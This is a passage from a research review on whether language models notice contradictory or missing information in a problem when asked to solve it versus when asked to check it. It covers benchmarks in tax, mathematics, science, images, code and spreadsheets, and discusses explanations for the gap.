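Two checkers with similar detection rates can also differ in how often they raise false alarms. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) asked models to find faults in database queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 85% of the defective queries and DeepSeek's reasoning model caught 89%, but Claude also flagged 5 of the 15 correct queries, while the DeepSeek model flagged none. Fifteen correct queries are too few to rank the models. On Yang and Wang's engineering problems, gpt-oss-120b's many false rejections lower its d′ to about 0.9.

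Two of the larger comparisons lack a control for the input check because they did not try it on sound inputs. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used three versions of each mathematics problem: sound, flawed, and flawed with an instruction to check the premises. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether science questions had "an issue" that prevented a valid answer, but used only faulty questions.

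The best model in that test, Qwen2.5-72B, flagged 95% of the faulty questions. If it also flagged 1% of sound questions, its d′ would be about 4, but d′ would fall to 1.6 if it flagged 50% of them and to zero if it flagged 95%. Ahn and colleagues measured a similar rate on sound questions, but for a model they had trained to choose between diagnosing a question and answering it. It chose to diagnose 54% of the faulty questions, about 32% of the sound questions in a set on causal judgement and 20% in a set of difficult science questions, though it often went on to answer the sound ones anyway. These rates can't replace the false-alarm rates missing from the first test, because both the model and the prompt were different.

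Detection rates still have some value without a comparison set of sound problems, especially when the scoring is strict. Li and colleagues counted a detection only if the reply correctly identified the flaw in the premises, so a model could not score well by objecting vaguely to everything. Their results are good evidence that models can find many of these flaws when told to look, but they don't show how many flaws the same models would wrongly report in a sound problem. *MMPCBench* also calculates its main detection score from flawed inputs alone, so a high score doesn't rule out frequent false alarms.

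## The same contrast in mathematics, science, images and code

In the tax study, the input check is a separate call, the solver can return only a number or null, and sound cases go through both tasks. Researchers in other fields have made similar comparisons, but most of their tests lack at least one of these features. In many of these tests, a defect also counts as caught if the model mentions it anywhere in its reply, even if the model still gives an answer.

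### Mathematics: one extra instruction

Li and colleagues released the Premise Critique Bench, a set of flawed mathematics problems, in May 2025. It has 1,200 base problems, 100 for each combination of three difficulty levels and four kinds of error:

- A new premise contradicts a stated one. For example, a school has twice as many boys as girls and also three times as many.
- A new statement contradicts something that follows from the premises. One girl's name has six letters, her sister's name has four more than half that number, and her sister's name has five. (It should have seven.)
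- The user supplies the start of a solution that contains a mistake, such as 100 − 60 = 30, and asks the model to finish it.
- The user supplies a full solution that contains a mistake, then asks about something else in it.

The first two kinds resemble the contradictions in the tax cases. In the other two, the problem is sound and the mistake is in the steps of someone's solution, so finding it is more like checking an answer.

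Each model received every flawed problem twice, once alone and once with the added sentence "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering" and an instruction to report any it found. Both versions asked for a solution. For nine of the 15 models, the table shows the percentage of flawed problems in which each one reported the flaw. All 15 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

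| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| o3-mini | 14.4 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 | 39.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 28.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.2 | 53.5 | 26.3 |

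Every model improved by at least 26 points. As in the tax study, the models differed less when told to look for faults than without that instruction. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini reported flaws at the same rate with the instruction, but without it GPT-4.1 reported about twice as many as o3-mini.

The tax study had no prompt that asked for Alice's tax and also mentioned conflicting facts. The version with the instruction resembles that missing prompt, and its extra sentence raised the rate above 50% for all 15 models. So for these problems, a request for a solution doesn't prevent detection when the prompt also asks for a check. The models may have checked first and then solved, as the instruction told them to. The instruction's false-alarm rate is unknown.

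The scoring also differs from the tax study's. In the school problem, a school with 60 girls has one teacher for every five students. DeepSeek-V3 pointed out that the problem's two ratios conflict, chose the second and answered that there are 48 teachers. Li and colleagues present this reply as a success, which it is for a person reading it. The first ratio would give 36, however, and a program that read only the final number would receive 48 with no sign of the conflict. The figures in both columns of the table would probably be lower if models earned credit only for withholding an answer.

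Some failures look just like GPT-5 mini's $6,621. In one problem, a payphone call costs $0.25 a minute for the first 16 minutes and $0.20 a minute after that. The inserted sentence puts the price at $0.30 a minute. Asked for the cost of a 36-minute call, DeepSeek-V3 answered $8.00, which is correct for the original problem, and did not mention the $0.30 price.

### Which flaws the models reported unprompted

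Without the instruction, models did best on direct contradictions between premises, and DeepSeek-V3 reported more than 55% of them. They did worse when the conflict appeared only after some inference, and worst on partial solutions that contained a mistake. The overall figures therefore understate how often models report the kind of conflict in Alice's case. This breakdown covers only the prompt without the instruction, so it doesn't show whether the gap is also smaller for direct contradictions.

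Harder problems lowered the rates too. The easiest level consists of school word problems, the middle one of questions from Chinese college entrance exams, and the hardest of competition problems. DeepSeek-V3 fell from about 48% on the easiest level to 29% on the hardest, which was still the best result at that level. The flaw in a hard problem may be more difficult to spot, or the problem may take up more of the model's effort. These explanations are difficult to separate because the problems differ in many other ways.

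Training a model to reason before it answers had no consistent effect on how often it reported flaws. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off. The largest of them reported 35.3% of flaws unprompted with reasoning on and 24.7% with it off, while its rate with the instruction stayed at 70%. But the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reported about half as many flaws unprompted as DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini, also a reasoning model, had the lowest rate of all.

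Flaws also made replies longer. On easy problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens (words or parts of words) when the problem was sound and 2,590 when it was flawed. When it was instructed to check, its replies to flawed problems averaged 1,014 tokens. Even o4-mini, which hardly ever reported a flaw unprompted, wrote more than twice as much on flawed problems as on sound ones.

### Science: three ways of asking

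GPT-4.1 inserted the errors in the Premise Critique Bench, and artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones people make. For FaultyScience, a set of questions from March 2026, Ahn and colleagues instead asked about 100 undergraduate and graduate students for science questions with natural errors, such as impossible set-ups or missing conditions. They removed questions that were unscientific or obviously broken, then had two annotators independently judge each remaining one.

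Both annotators called 2,610 questions faulty, and another 13,198 were called faulty by only one. The test set consists of 1,000 questions that both called faulty, 125 from each of eight disciplines. In the full collection, 36% of the questions have a consistency error, 28% have nonsensical content, 25% lack information and 12% contain incorrect information. The scores therefore measure how models handle other faults as well as contradictions.

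One question in the paper describes a program that sorts items into two equally large classes, positive and negative, with 95% accuracy, 90% precision and 85% recall. It asks for the F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall. GPT-4 put the numbers into the formula and got 0.874. When asked whether the question was problematic, it replied that the three figures cannot all be true.

GPT-4's second answer was correct. With 100 positive and 100 negative items, for example, a recall of 85% means the program finds 85 of the positives, and a precision of 90% means it wrongly labels about nine negatives as positive. It then gets 85 positives and about 91 negatives right, an accuracy of 88%. Finding the conflict takes more arithmetic than the F1 formula requires.

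Ahn and colleagues tested the same models on the same questions with three prompts. The first asked for an answer. The second also told the model to identify any issues in the question that prevented an answer. The third asked only whether the question had an issue that prevented a valid answer, and why. The table gives the percentage of faulty questions for which each model recognised the fault.

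| Model | Plain request | Request with a hint | Direct question about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |

The gap between the plain request and the direct question is as large as 84 points, for Qwen2.5-72B. But the request with a hint is a closer match than the plain request for the tax study's solving prompt, which told the model that it could return null. Both prompts let the model decline without telling it to look for faults. The gap between the request with a hint and the direct question is 40 points for GPT-4, 47 for Mixtral, 55 for Qwen2.5-72B and 66 for Llama 3.3. These gaps are still large and overlap with the tax study's range of 34 to 83 points.

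Permission to object helped much less than the instruction to check in the mathematics test. The four models given permission caught 25% to 49% of the faults, while the 15 models that Li and colleagues told to check caught 54% to 78%. Telling a model to look for faults may matter more than letting it object. But the two tests used different models and questions, so this is only a guess until someone tries both wordings on the same problems.

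Ahn and colleagues' third prompt closely resembles the tax check because it replaces the request for an answer altogether, but the test includes no sound questions as a control. The models are also old. Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4 came out in 2023, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 in 2024, and none of them writes a separate reasoning trace before its answer. The results are good evidence that the contrast existed in that generation of models, well beyond tax and arithmetic, but little evidence of how large it is now. The paper's analysis of why the models failed and its training method for reducing the failures are relevant to how a request for an answer shapes a reply.

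### Pictures that conflict with the request

With images, a contradiction may lie in the picture, in the text or between the two. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Yan, Li and colleagues assembled 654 test cases, each pairing a picture with an instruction that looks reasonable but has a hidden problem. In one case, a web page advertises a lipstick as a MAC product, but its specification table gives the brand as "Petansy". In others, the instruction refers to an object that isn't in the picture, could refer to several objects, or asks for something impossible.

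The researchers first gave six models the picture and the instruction, and another model judged whether each reply dealt with the hidden problem. They then used the same pictures and instructions with a yes-or-no question about the problem. For the web pages, the question was whether the page contained any inconsistency relevant to the task. The table shows the percentage correct for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage.

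| Hidden problem | Pairs | o3: instruction only | o3: direct question | GPT-4o: instruction only | GPT-4o: direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing | 142 | 28.2 | 96.5 | 44.4 | 90.1 |
| Several possible objects | 82 | 37.8 | 97.6 | 37.0 | 95.1 |
| Contradictory facts | 272 | 25.4 | 75.4 | 32.4 | 28.7 |
| Impossible task | 158 | 41.8 | 78.5 | 31.6 | 89.8 |
| All | 654 | 31.5 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 65.1 |

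For o3, the direct question raised the score in every category. As in the tax study, the check is a separate task that requires no solution. But the direct questions are more specific than the tax check because each one names the kind of problem to look for. Deciding whether there are several matching computers on a desk is a much narrower task than deciding whether anything is wrong.

GPT-4o's results on contradictions are an exception. When it was asked about them directly, its score fell from 32.4% to 28.7%, a small drop that could be chance. Its score in the other three categories combined rose from about 38% to 91%, so its overall improvement came entirely from those categories and not from contradictions, the kind of defect that matters most for comparison with tax.

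GPT-4o may have had trouble finding conflicts spread across a crowded page. The yes-or-no format may have made this harder, because a model without a reasoning stage has little chance to compare one part of the page with another. When Yan and colleagues asked for written reasoning first, GPT-4o recognised at least 37.5% of the contradictions in its reasoning, more than it reported under the direct question. A model asked to check an input therefore won't always report the contradictions it can notice, particularly if it must answer in one word.

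The questions are also a problem, because the right answer seems to be the same throughout each category. It is "no" for missing objects and impossible tasks, and "yes" for multiple objects and contradictions. A model with a habit of answering "no" would do well in the first two categories and badly in the other two. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, fits this pattern, scoring 96% and 76% where the answer was "no" but 18% and 3% where it was "yes". GPT-4o doesn't have this habit, since it got 95% of the questions about multiple objects right. But the test had no sound web pages, so o3's 75% on contradictions could partly reflect a readiness to answer "yes".

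### Pictures with flawed mathematics problems

ISEval, the test set in *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, applies the method of the Premise Critique Bench to mathematics problems with pictures. Some researchers worked on both. The ISEval team used GPT-4o to write seven kinds of error into the text of the problems, with 300 examples of each, and had people review the results. The two conditions differed only in whether the prompt included an instruction to check the premises. The model still had to solve the problem, as in the Premise Critique Bench.

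The contradictory problems give two conditions that cannot both hold, such as different values for the same quantity. The table compares spontaneous detection (without the instruction) with guided detection (with it) for the four commercial models in the test, all released by mid-2025.

| Model | All errors: spontaneous | All errors: guided | Contradictions: spontaneous | Contradictions: guided |
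|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 55.1 | 3.3 | 39.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 39.1 | 4.0 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0 | 57.7 | 13.3 | 27.7 |
| Grok 3 | 15.1 | 58.1 | 7.7 | 29.0 |

The instruction helped with contradictions, but none of the four models caught more than 39% of them even with it. The six open models caught between 9% and 31%, while the models in the tax check caught 69% to 83%. With pictures, much of the difficulty remains after a model is told to look for errors. Flawed reasoning in the text was much easier for the models to detect, and GPT-4o caught 84% of those errors when guided.

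It is unclear why contradictions were so hard here when they were the easiest flaws in the Premise Critique Bench. A contradiction in the text may also conflict with the picture, and a model that can read a value from the picture may treat the text as a slip and carry on. The models did usually take a side when text and picture were at odds. GPT-4o followed the picture in 55% of such cases and the text in 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned further towards the picture, at 63%, while Grok 3 preferred the text, at 56%. (These figures cover four of the seven kinds of error, including missing conditions and misused terms.)

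### Code: programs that still run

Requests for software also contain contradictions, and a model has more ways to respond when writing a program than when calculating a tax amount. The model can follow one requirement, try to satisfy both, or write a comment about the conflict. This makes the code studies harder to compare with the tax cases, and some of the code studies never ask the model to check the input.

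Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, rewrote the tasks in two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, to make them contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They then ran the programs that models wrote for these tasks against the original tests. On HumanEval, GPT-4 passed 73.8% of the original tasks but only 6.7% of the contradictory versions. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, fell from 86.0% to 8.5%.

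The tests come from the original tasks, so passing them corresponds to answer preservation. Whereas GPT-5 mini kept about 77% of its accuracy on the tax cases, GPT-4 kept only about 9% of its original success, so it usually didn't ignore the added requirement. In one of the researchers' examples, the original task is to write a function that returns the volume of a triangular prism, and the contradictory version mixes requests for code output and a written formula. The model returned both and failed because the tests expected a single value.

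GPT-4 also rarely declined to write a program. It wrote one that ran without errors for 95% of the contradictory HumanEval tasks, so it declined at most 5% of them. The test results can't show whether it mentioned the conflict alongside the code.

Larbi and colleagues did include an input check, and unlike most of the studies in other fields, it had sound controls. They asked seven models to label 300 original and 300 rewritten descriptions as clear or unclear. The models' scores on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labelling and 0 for guessing, ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. For a model that makes equally many mistakes on clear and unclear descriptions, 0.47 means that about 73% of its labels are right. Contradictions were the easiest of the three defects for most models to classify, but even the best check was fairly weak. The other half of the study records only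 whether programs pass tests, so the solve-check gap can't be calculated without an abstention rate to subtract.

### Late 2026: the conflict appears in the summary

Newer models behave quite differently when they have room to comment. In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) proposes a method for checking AI-written software against the original request. In the evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each wrote code for ten tasks in November 2026. Every task contained one planted conflict that the models were not warned about.

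One task was a checkout function for an online shop. Orders of $50 or more ship free, and adding items to the cart must never lower the total. With the shop's shipping fee, a cart worth $49.99 costs $54.98, but a cart worth $50.00 costs $50.00, so the two rules conflict. Haiku charged for shipping at $50.00, Opus cut the fee for carts just below the threshold, and Sonnet kept the shipping rule and let the total fall.

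In the other nine tasks, all three models made the same choice. One task requires a program to show the last four digits of a card number but never more than a quarter of its digits. These rules conflict for numbers with fewer than 16 digits, and all three models followed the second rule. Another requires a program to keep retrying a payment but also to stop after three attempts, and all three models stopped after three. In eight of the nine tasks, the three models' programs behaved identically in every trial. So if several models respond to a request in the same way, their agreement is not evidence that the request is free of contradictions.

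All 30 programs passed the tests that the models had written for them, but the models mentioned the conflict in 25 of the 30 summaries of their work. Opus also mentioned it in 81 of 90 further replies written without access to tools. One task, about a loyalty scheme, had a conflict that no summary or reply mentioned, and it accounts for three of the five summaries that omitted the conflict. If the 90 replies were spread evenly over the ten tasks, Opus mentioned the conflict in every reply on the other nine.

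The 83% rate, reached without any prompt to look for conflicts, is far higher than anything in the older studies of mathematics, science or pictures. It doesn't show that the tax gap has closed, because GPT-5 mini had nowhere to put a remark. The coding models also produced a definite result from contradictory requirements, but they could explain their choice. A developer who reads the summary can reverse that choice, but an automated system that accepts any code that passes its tests would miss the warning.

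The study is small. Shashank is its only author, all the models come from one company, and another model graded the summaries, with some checks by hand. The ten tasks also have no versions without a conflict, so the study could not detect a habit of reporting conflicts everywhere. A separate test with sound controls uses 20 short programming problems, each in its original form and in three rewrites, one ambiguous, one inconsistent and one incomplete. A Claude model told to ask before coding raised questions about 56 of the 60 rewrites and only one of the 20 originals.

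That result corresponds to a Matthews coefficient of about 0.85, compared with at most 0.47 for the older models that Larbi and colleagues tested. The instructions and rewrites differed, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that newer models are much better at checking short programming tasks.

### Which requirement a model follows

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, studied how models choose between two incompatible descriptions of a task. For example, one description might be the formula 2x + 3 and the other an instruction in ordinary words to double x and add 5. For x = 4, the formula gives 11 and the instruction gives 13, so a model's answer shows which description it followed. The researchers created 550 conflicts of this kind and varied the form and order of the descriptions.

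When a formal description conflicted with one in ordinary language, models followed the formal one in 87% of the responses that matched either description. When a formal description conflicted with worked examples, the figure was 93%. Order mattered little in most comparisons, with models following the second description 51% to 55% of the time. But they followed the second 68% of the time when the two forms were similar, with one a formal description and the other the same kind of description written in natural language. Order may therefore matter in the tax cases too, since their conflicting facts are both plain English sentences.

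The mathematical test has no input check. Its prompt explicitly asks for a final answer, and only that answer is scored. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 5.1% of the answers matched neither description. Some of these could be ordinary mistakes, so the models declined to choose at most about 5% of the time. Their choices follow a pattern, which is hard to explain if models overlook one of the descriptions at random. But the pattern could come from a habit of favouring formulas, so it doesn't prove that a model noticed the conflict.

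### Medicine, finance and other areas of law

People make decisions like those in the tax cases from patient records, company accounts and contracts, but none of these studies compares how a model behaves when solving and when checking contradictory versions of such documents. Wang and colleagues extended their method to clinical rules and to code, but again to see which rule a model would follow. Ahn and colleagues include medicine among the subjects in FaultyScience, but their comparison of the three prompts combines all subjects.

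Patient records would be a hard test because the facts in them change. A patient may weigh 82 kg in March and 76 kg in June, and a record may list an allergy that a later test ruled out. A check that flagged every such pair as a contradiction would be useless, while a solver that always used the latest entry would often be right. Tax cases about a single year and most mathematics problems largely avoid this difficulty.

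The other large gap in the evidence concerns newer models. The comparisons of prompts in mathematics, science and images all use models from mid-2025 or earlier. Models from 2026 were tested on the coding tasks, Wang and colleagues' conflicting descriptions, and Yang and Wang's impossible engineering problems, but none of these tests repeats the tax design in full.

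## First explanation: a solver stops for a missing value, not for two that conflict

Sadowski and Chudziak offer a conjecture about why models calculate through a contradiction. A missing number leaves one step of the calculation without an input, so the model can't go on. A contradiction gives that step two competing inputs, so the model can continue, probably by defaulting to one of them.

### Where Alice's calculation would halt

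Alice's tax takes three steps:

1. Use the filing status to choose a rate schedule and a standard deduction.
2. Subtract the deduction and the exemptions from her pay.
3. Apply the schedule to what is left.

With the number removed, the text says only that Alice "had income". Step 1 still works, because the text gives her filing status. At step 2 the model has to subtract $7,000 in deduction and exemptions from an unknown amount, which it can't do without inventing a figure.

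In the contradictory version, the model has to choose a filing status at step 1. Separate filing leads to $6,621 and joint filing to $4,382. The model can finish the calculation either way, and neither choice produces an absurd figure that might prompt it to recheck the facts. It will notice the conflict only if it compares the two sentences about filing, which the arithmetic never requires.

*FlowEdit* (2026) trains models to list every valid way of resolving a conflict. It describes a mathematical problem with conflicting conditions as typically "multiply solvable" rather than unsolvable, because each consistent subset of the conditions has its own answer. The contradictory version of Alice's problem has two answers, while the version that omits her pay has an unlimited number and no figure to start from.

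The tax study recorded only final answers, so it can't confirm this conjecture. But the conjecture predicts that supplying a value should make a model that stopped for lack of one carry on, even if nothing in the original problem supports that value.

### Usable and inert premises

Madiraju tested something close to this prediction with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each question included an extra premise that the problem did not support. One problem gives no prices, and its question begins either "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3" or "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". Both versions then ask for the total in dollars. The two premises are equally unsupported, but only the price can be used in a calculation.

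When given the birthplace, a model replied that it could not determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. The same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 when given the price, without mentioning where the price came from.

Madiraju tested four open models on 150 items for each kind of premise, and repeated the test with premises about people who do not appear in the problem. The table shows the results for premises about people who do appear. "Flagged" means the reply said the question could not be answered from the information given, and "answered" means it gave an answer anyway.

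| Model | Flagged: inert | Flagged: usable | Answered: inert | Answered: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

In both versions of the test, a usable premise lowered flagging by 8 to 30 points and raised answering by 9 to 37 points. All 16 comparisons stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

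Some pairs in the table add up to more than 100% because a reply can flag a flaw and still give an answer. Gemma 4 E2B must have done both in at least 22% of its replies to inert premises. So a model doesn't always stop when it recognises a gap.

The models also flagged many of the usable premises, and three of the four flagged more than half. Within each family, flagging dropped less in the larger model. The largest model had only 26 billion parameters, and Madiraju ran a compressed version of it, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a leading model from late 2026.

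### Asserted facts and corrupted steps

In a second test, the question either asked for a fact missing from the passage or asserted that same fact. For example, a passage might not say how many settlements the Normans controlled. When the question asks for that number, the model replies that the passage doesn't give it. But the model answers 4,800 when the question states that the Normans controlled 12 settlements with 400 inhabitants each and asks for the total population.

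On the word problems, assertion lowered the flagging rate from 86.7% to 48.7% for Gemma 4 E2B, from 67.3% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 82.7% to 72.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Madiraju also tested the models on passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set. Gemma's rate fell by 42 percentage points, but the Qwen models flagged at least 94% of the questions in either form.

Madiraju calls the Qwen results on SQuAD uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum. But the account predicts a fall, and starting near the maximum could only hide a rise. The two Qwen models almost always objected even though they had a usable number, which looks like evidence against the account, at least for questions about a passage. Perhaps including a passage makes it clearer that the answer should come from the text.

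The third test is the closest to a contradiction. Madiraju took a chain of reasoning and either deleted an intermediate value or replaced it with a wrong one, then had Gemma 4 E2B continue. A wrong value conflicts with the problem, so the model could catch it by redoing the step. It reached the correct answer much less often after a wrong value than after a deletion:

| Position of the changed value | Correct after deletion | Correct after corruption |
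|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

The model flagged only 34% of the wrong values. It seems to work out a value again when that value has been deleted, but it can use a wrong value without working anything out. This evidence comes from a single small model, and the conflict is between a problem and someone's working, not between two stated facts.

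### Accepting a premise can be reasonable

The model may not have made a mistake in the Jones example. When someone says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", a helpful listener works out the total on that assumption. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation, meaning that people in a conversation normally let a speaker add to what they all take for granted. On this view, $42 is a correct conditional answer. Only the usable premise makes the question answerable, and the models responded to that difference between it and the inert one.

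Madiraju largely accepts this. No prompt in the main experiment told the models to reject premises that appeared only in the question, so the results don't show that models fail a check they were asked to make. Madiraju claims only that whether a model questions a premise depends strongly on whether the premise gives it something to use. Madiraju adds that this matters most when a premise comes from a search result, a software tool or another AI system, where it doesn't carry a user's right to stipulate facts. On SQuAD, models also sometimes went beyond conditional reasoning and wrote that "the passage states" a premise that appeared only in the question.

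The objection still limits what the experiment can show about tax. Although the $3 price is unsupported, it contradicts nothing in the problem, so a listener can accept it along with everything else. But nobody can accept both sentences about how Alice and Bob filed. The main experiment therefore supports the part of the conjecture about missing values better than the part about conflicting ones. Madiraju says one of the most important next tests is to use premises that directly contradict the problem.

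### Conflicting values in tables

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on spreadsheets with missing or conflicting data. The researchers started with questions that data files could answer, then damaged the files by either deleting necessary evidence or making it conflict. Some of the conflicting files contained two irreconcilable values for one fact, and others used the same heading for columns that meant different things. The models analysed the files with Python.

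A reply scored one point if it declined for the right reason, half a point if it mentioned the problem but answered anyway, and zero otherwise. The average score was 16.49% for deleted evidence and 0.46% for conflicting evidence, and no model scored above 1.54% on the conflicts. This contrast is stronger than the tax study's in one respect, because table values can be missing in some files and conflicting in others, while the tax study removed only numbers and contradicted only categories.

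Shi and colleagues explain the failures much as the tax researchers do. They describe a "path-following bias", in which a model that has found a runnable way to process the data keeps going without checking whether the evidence still justifies it. This fits the finding that models did better when a whole column was missing than when the necessary cells were blank. A program that tries to read a missing column usually crashes, but one that averages a column with blank cells will often skip them and return a number.

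The size of the contrast may be misleading, though, because Alice's whole case fits in a few lines, while the files averaged well over 1,500 rows. A model that reads files that long through code may never see the two conflicting entries.

Models also fail to report conflicts in ordinary text. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models had to find a name in a text of about 1,000 words that gave two incompatible answers. Almost every reply gave one name and did not mention the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which left as little room for comment as the number field in the tax study. Without that instruction, the models reported more of the conflicts but still left out a large majority.

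### Gaps that don't stop the solver

The low score for deleted evidence counts against the conjecture. If a missing value halts the calculation, models should decline far more than a sixth of such questions. Qwen3.7-Plus's abstention rate of only 27.4% on the tax cases with a number removed also counts against it.

Qwen's many $0 answers suggest one way to save the account. A model that treats unstated income as zero has a value for step 2 and can finish the calculation. The conjecture then becomes that a missing value stops a model only if the model has no substitute for it. This is plausible, but unless researchers can predict which substitutes a model will accept, they can explain every failure to stop by saying that the model must have found one.

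Older reasoning models often didn't stop either. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. They counted a reply as an abstention if it identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for the premise. The table gives the average reply length in tokens for five of the 12 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 have no separate reasoning stage.

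| Model | Length: sound problem | Length: number missing | Abstention: number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and for most of them the extra text didn't help. They reread the question, guessed at what the user meant and tried out assumptions. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

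In 95.5% of its reasoning traces on the GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average at about the second step. These rates come only from defective questions, so they don't show how often the model also doubts sound ones. The missing number did disrupt the calculation, as expected under the conjecture, but the model then tried to work around it.

A missing value alone is evidently not enough to make a model decline to answer. Fan and colleagues made three other sets of questions that lacked necessary information, and DeepSeek-R1's results differed widely on two of them. One set paired stories with unrelated questions, such as a story about cookies followed by "How many pencils does she have?", and DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3% of these. The other set consisted of formulas with undefined letters, such as ln(a + b), and it abstained on only 6%. The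 mismatch between cookies and pencils may have been easier to act on than a missing number.

Some of the low abstention rates may also leave out acceptable replies. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes a model that silently invents the missing fact from one that states its assumption or answers in terms of the unknown quantity. Stating the assumption or answering in terms of the unknown would not count as abstention under Fan and colleagues' definition, although a reader would know what was missing.

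Reply lengths also cast doubt on the idea that models get past contradictions more easily than missing values. DeepSeek-R1's replies were about 2.6 times as long when a number was missing. On the easy problems in Li and colleagues' mathematics test, its replies to flawed problems were about 2.7 times as long as its replies to sound ones. The flaws in that test were contradictions and mistaken solution steps. The two sets of problems differ, so the similar ratios may be a coincidence. But if a contradiction only gave the model another value to use, there would be little reason for its replies to be so much longer.

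### Why would a check help?

Even with these exceptions, the account explains a fair amount about which defects models fail to flag. In both tax cases and tables, models abstain more often when evidence is missing than when it conflicts, and a usable value makes small models less likely to object. The account describes only a tendency, since models continue despite many gaps and stop at some premises they could have used.

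It also helps explain why a null answer from GPT-5 mini when solving was a good sign that a number was missing, while its "missing" label when checking the input was nearly useless. A calculation needs particular inputs, so attempting it reveals when one of them is missing. Comparing the facts with each other reveals conflicts, but doesn't clearly show which absent facts matter.

The account does not explain why a model fails to make that comparison while solving. Alice's case contains the same two sentences in both tasks, so the model has equal access to both values each time. Changing only the prompt changes what the model reports.

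The wording of the prompt also affects how often models ask about missing information. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems with a premise removed. On problems taken from MATH 500, a set of competition questions, the models asked for clarification 21% to 34% of the time when given only the problem, and 49% to 56% of the time when the prompt invited them to ask for any information they needed. They asked about at most 2.5% of the complete problems, so they weren't asking indiscriminately. The same premise was missing under both prompts, so an explanation based only on what the input supplies can't account for the difference.

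### The same fact, missing and contradicted

A proper test of the conjecture would remove a fact in one version of a problem and contradict the same fact in another. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come close in *ReliableMath*. They extracted necessary conditions from mathematics problems, then rewrote the problems by removing a condition or adding one that contradicted it. After checks by models and human experts, they had 537 problems with removals and 565 with contradictions. The experts rated the defect as obvious in 44% of the removals and 41% of the contradictions, so the two kinds are reasonably well matched. But the main results combine them, so we can't tell from those results whether models stop more often for one than for the other.

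In tax, the experiment needs four versions of Alice's case:

| Fact | Missing | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's pay | "Alice had income" | Her total pay was $39,212, and her total pay was $45,000 |
| Filing status | No statement of how the couple filed | They filed separately, and they filed jointly |

If the conjecture is right, models will abstain more often in the "missing" column, whichever fact is involved. If the rows differ more than the columns, the kind of fact matters more than the kind of defect. Each version and the sound case should also go through the input check, to show whether the model can recognise the defect at all.

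The missing filing status is the most informative of the four. A married couple can file in only two ways, so leaving the status out allows the same two answers as stating both, $6,621 and $4,382. If models abstained when the text gave no status but answered when it gave two, they would be answering because the text states a value. If they answered in both cases, a short list of options would be enough for them to answer, and the distinction between a missing value and a conflict would matter less than Sadowski and Chudziak suppose.

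## Second explanation: a request for an answer settles the task before the input is judged

Models object to a defect when asked to check the input but answer despite the same defect when asked to solve the problem, so the request itself may be part of the cause. Ahn and colleagues attribute the difference to how language models write. A model produces its reply one token at a time, based on the prompt and the text so far, and nothing in this process makes it decide first whether to answer or object. If a reply to Alice's case opens with her pay and her standard deduction, the most likely continuation is more arithmetic.

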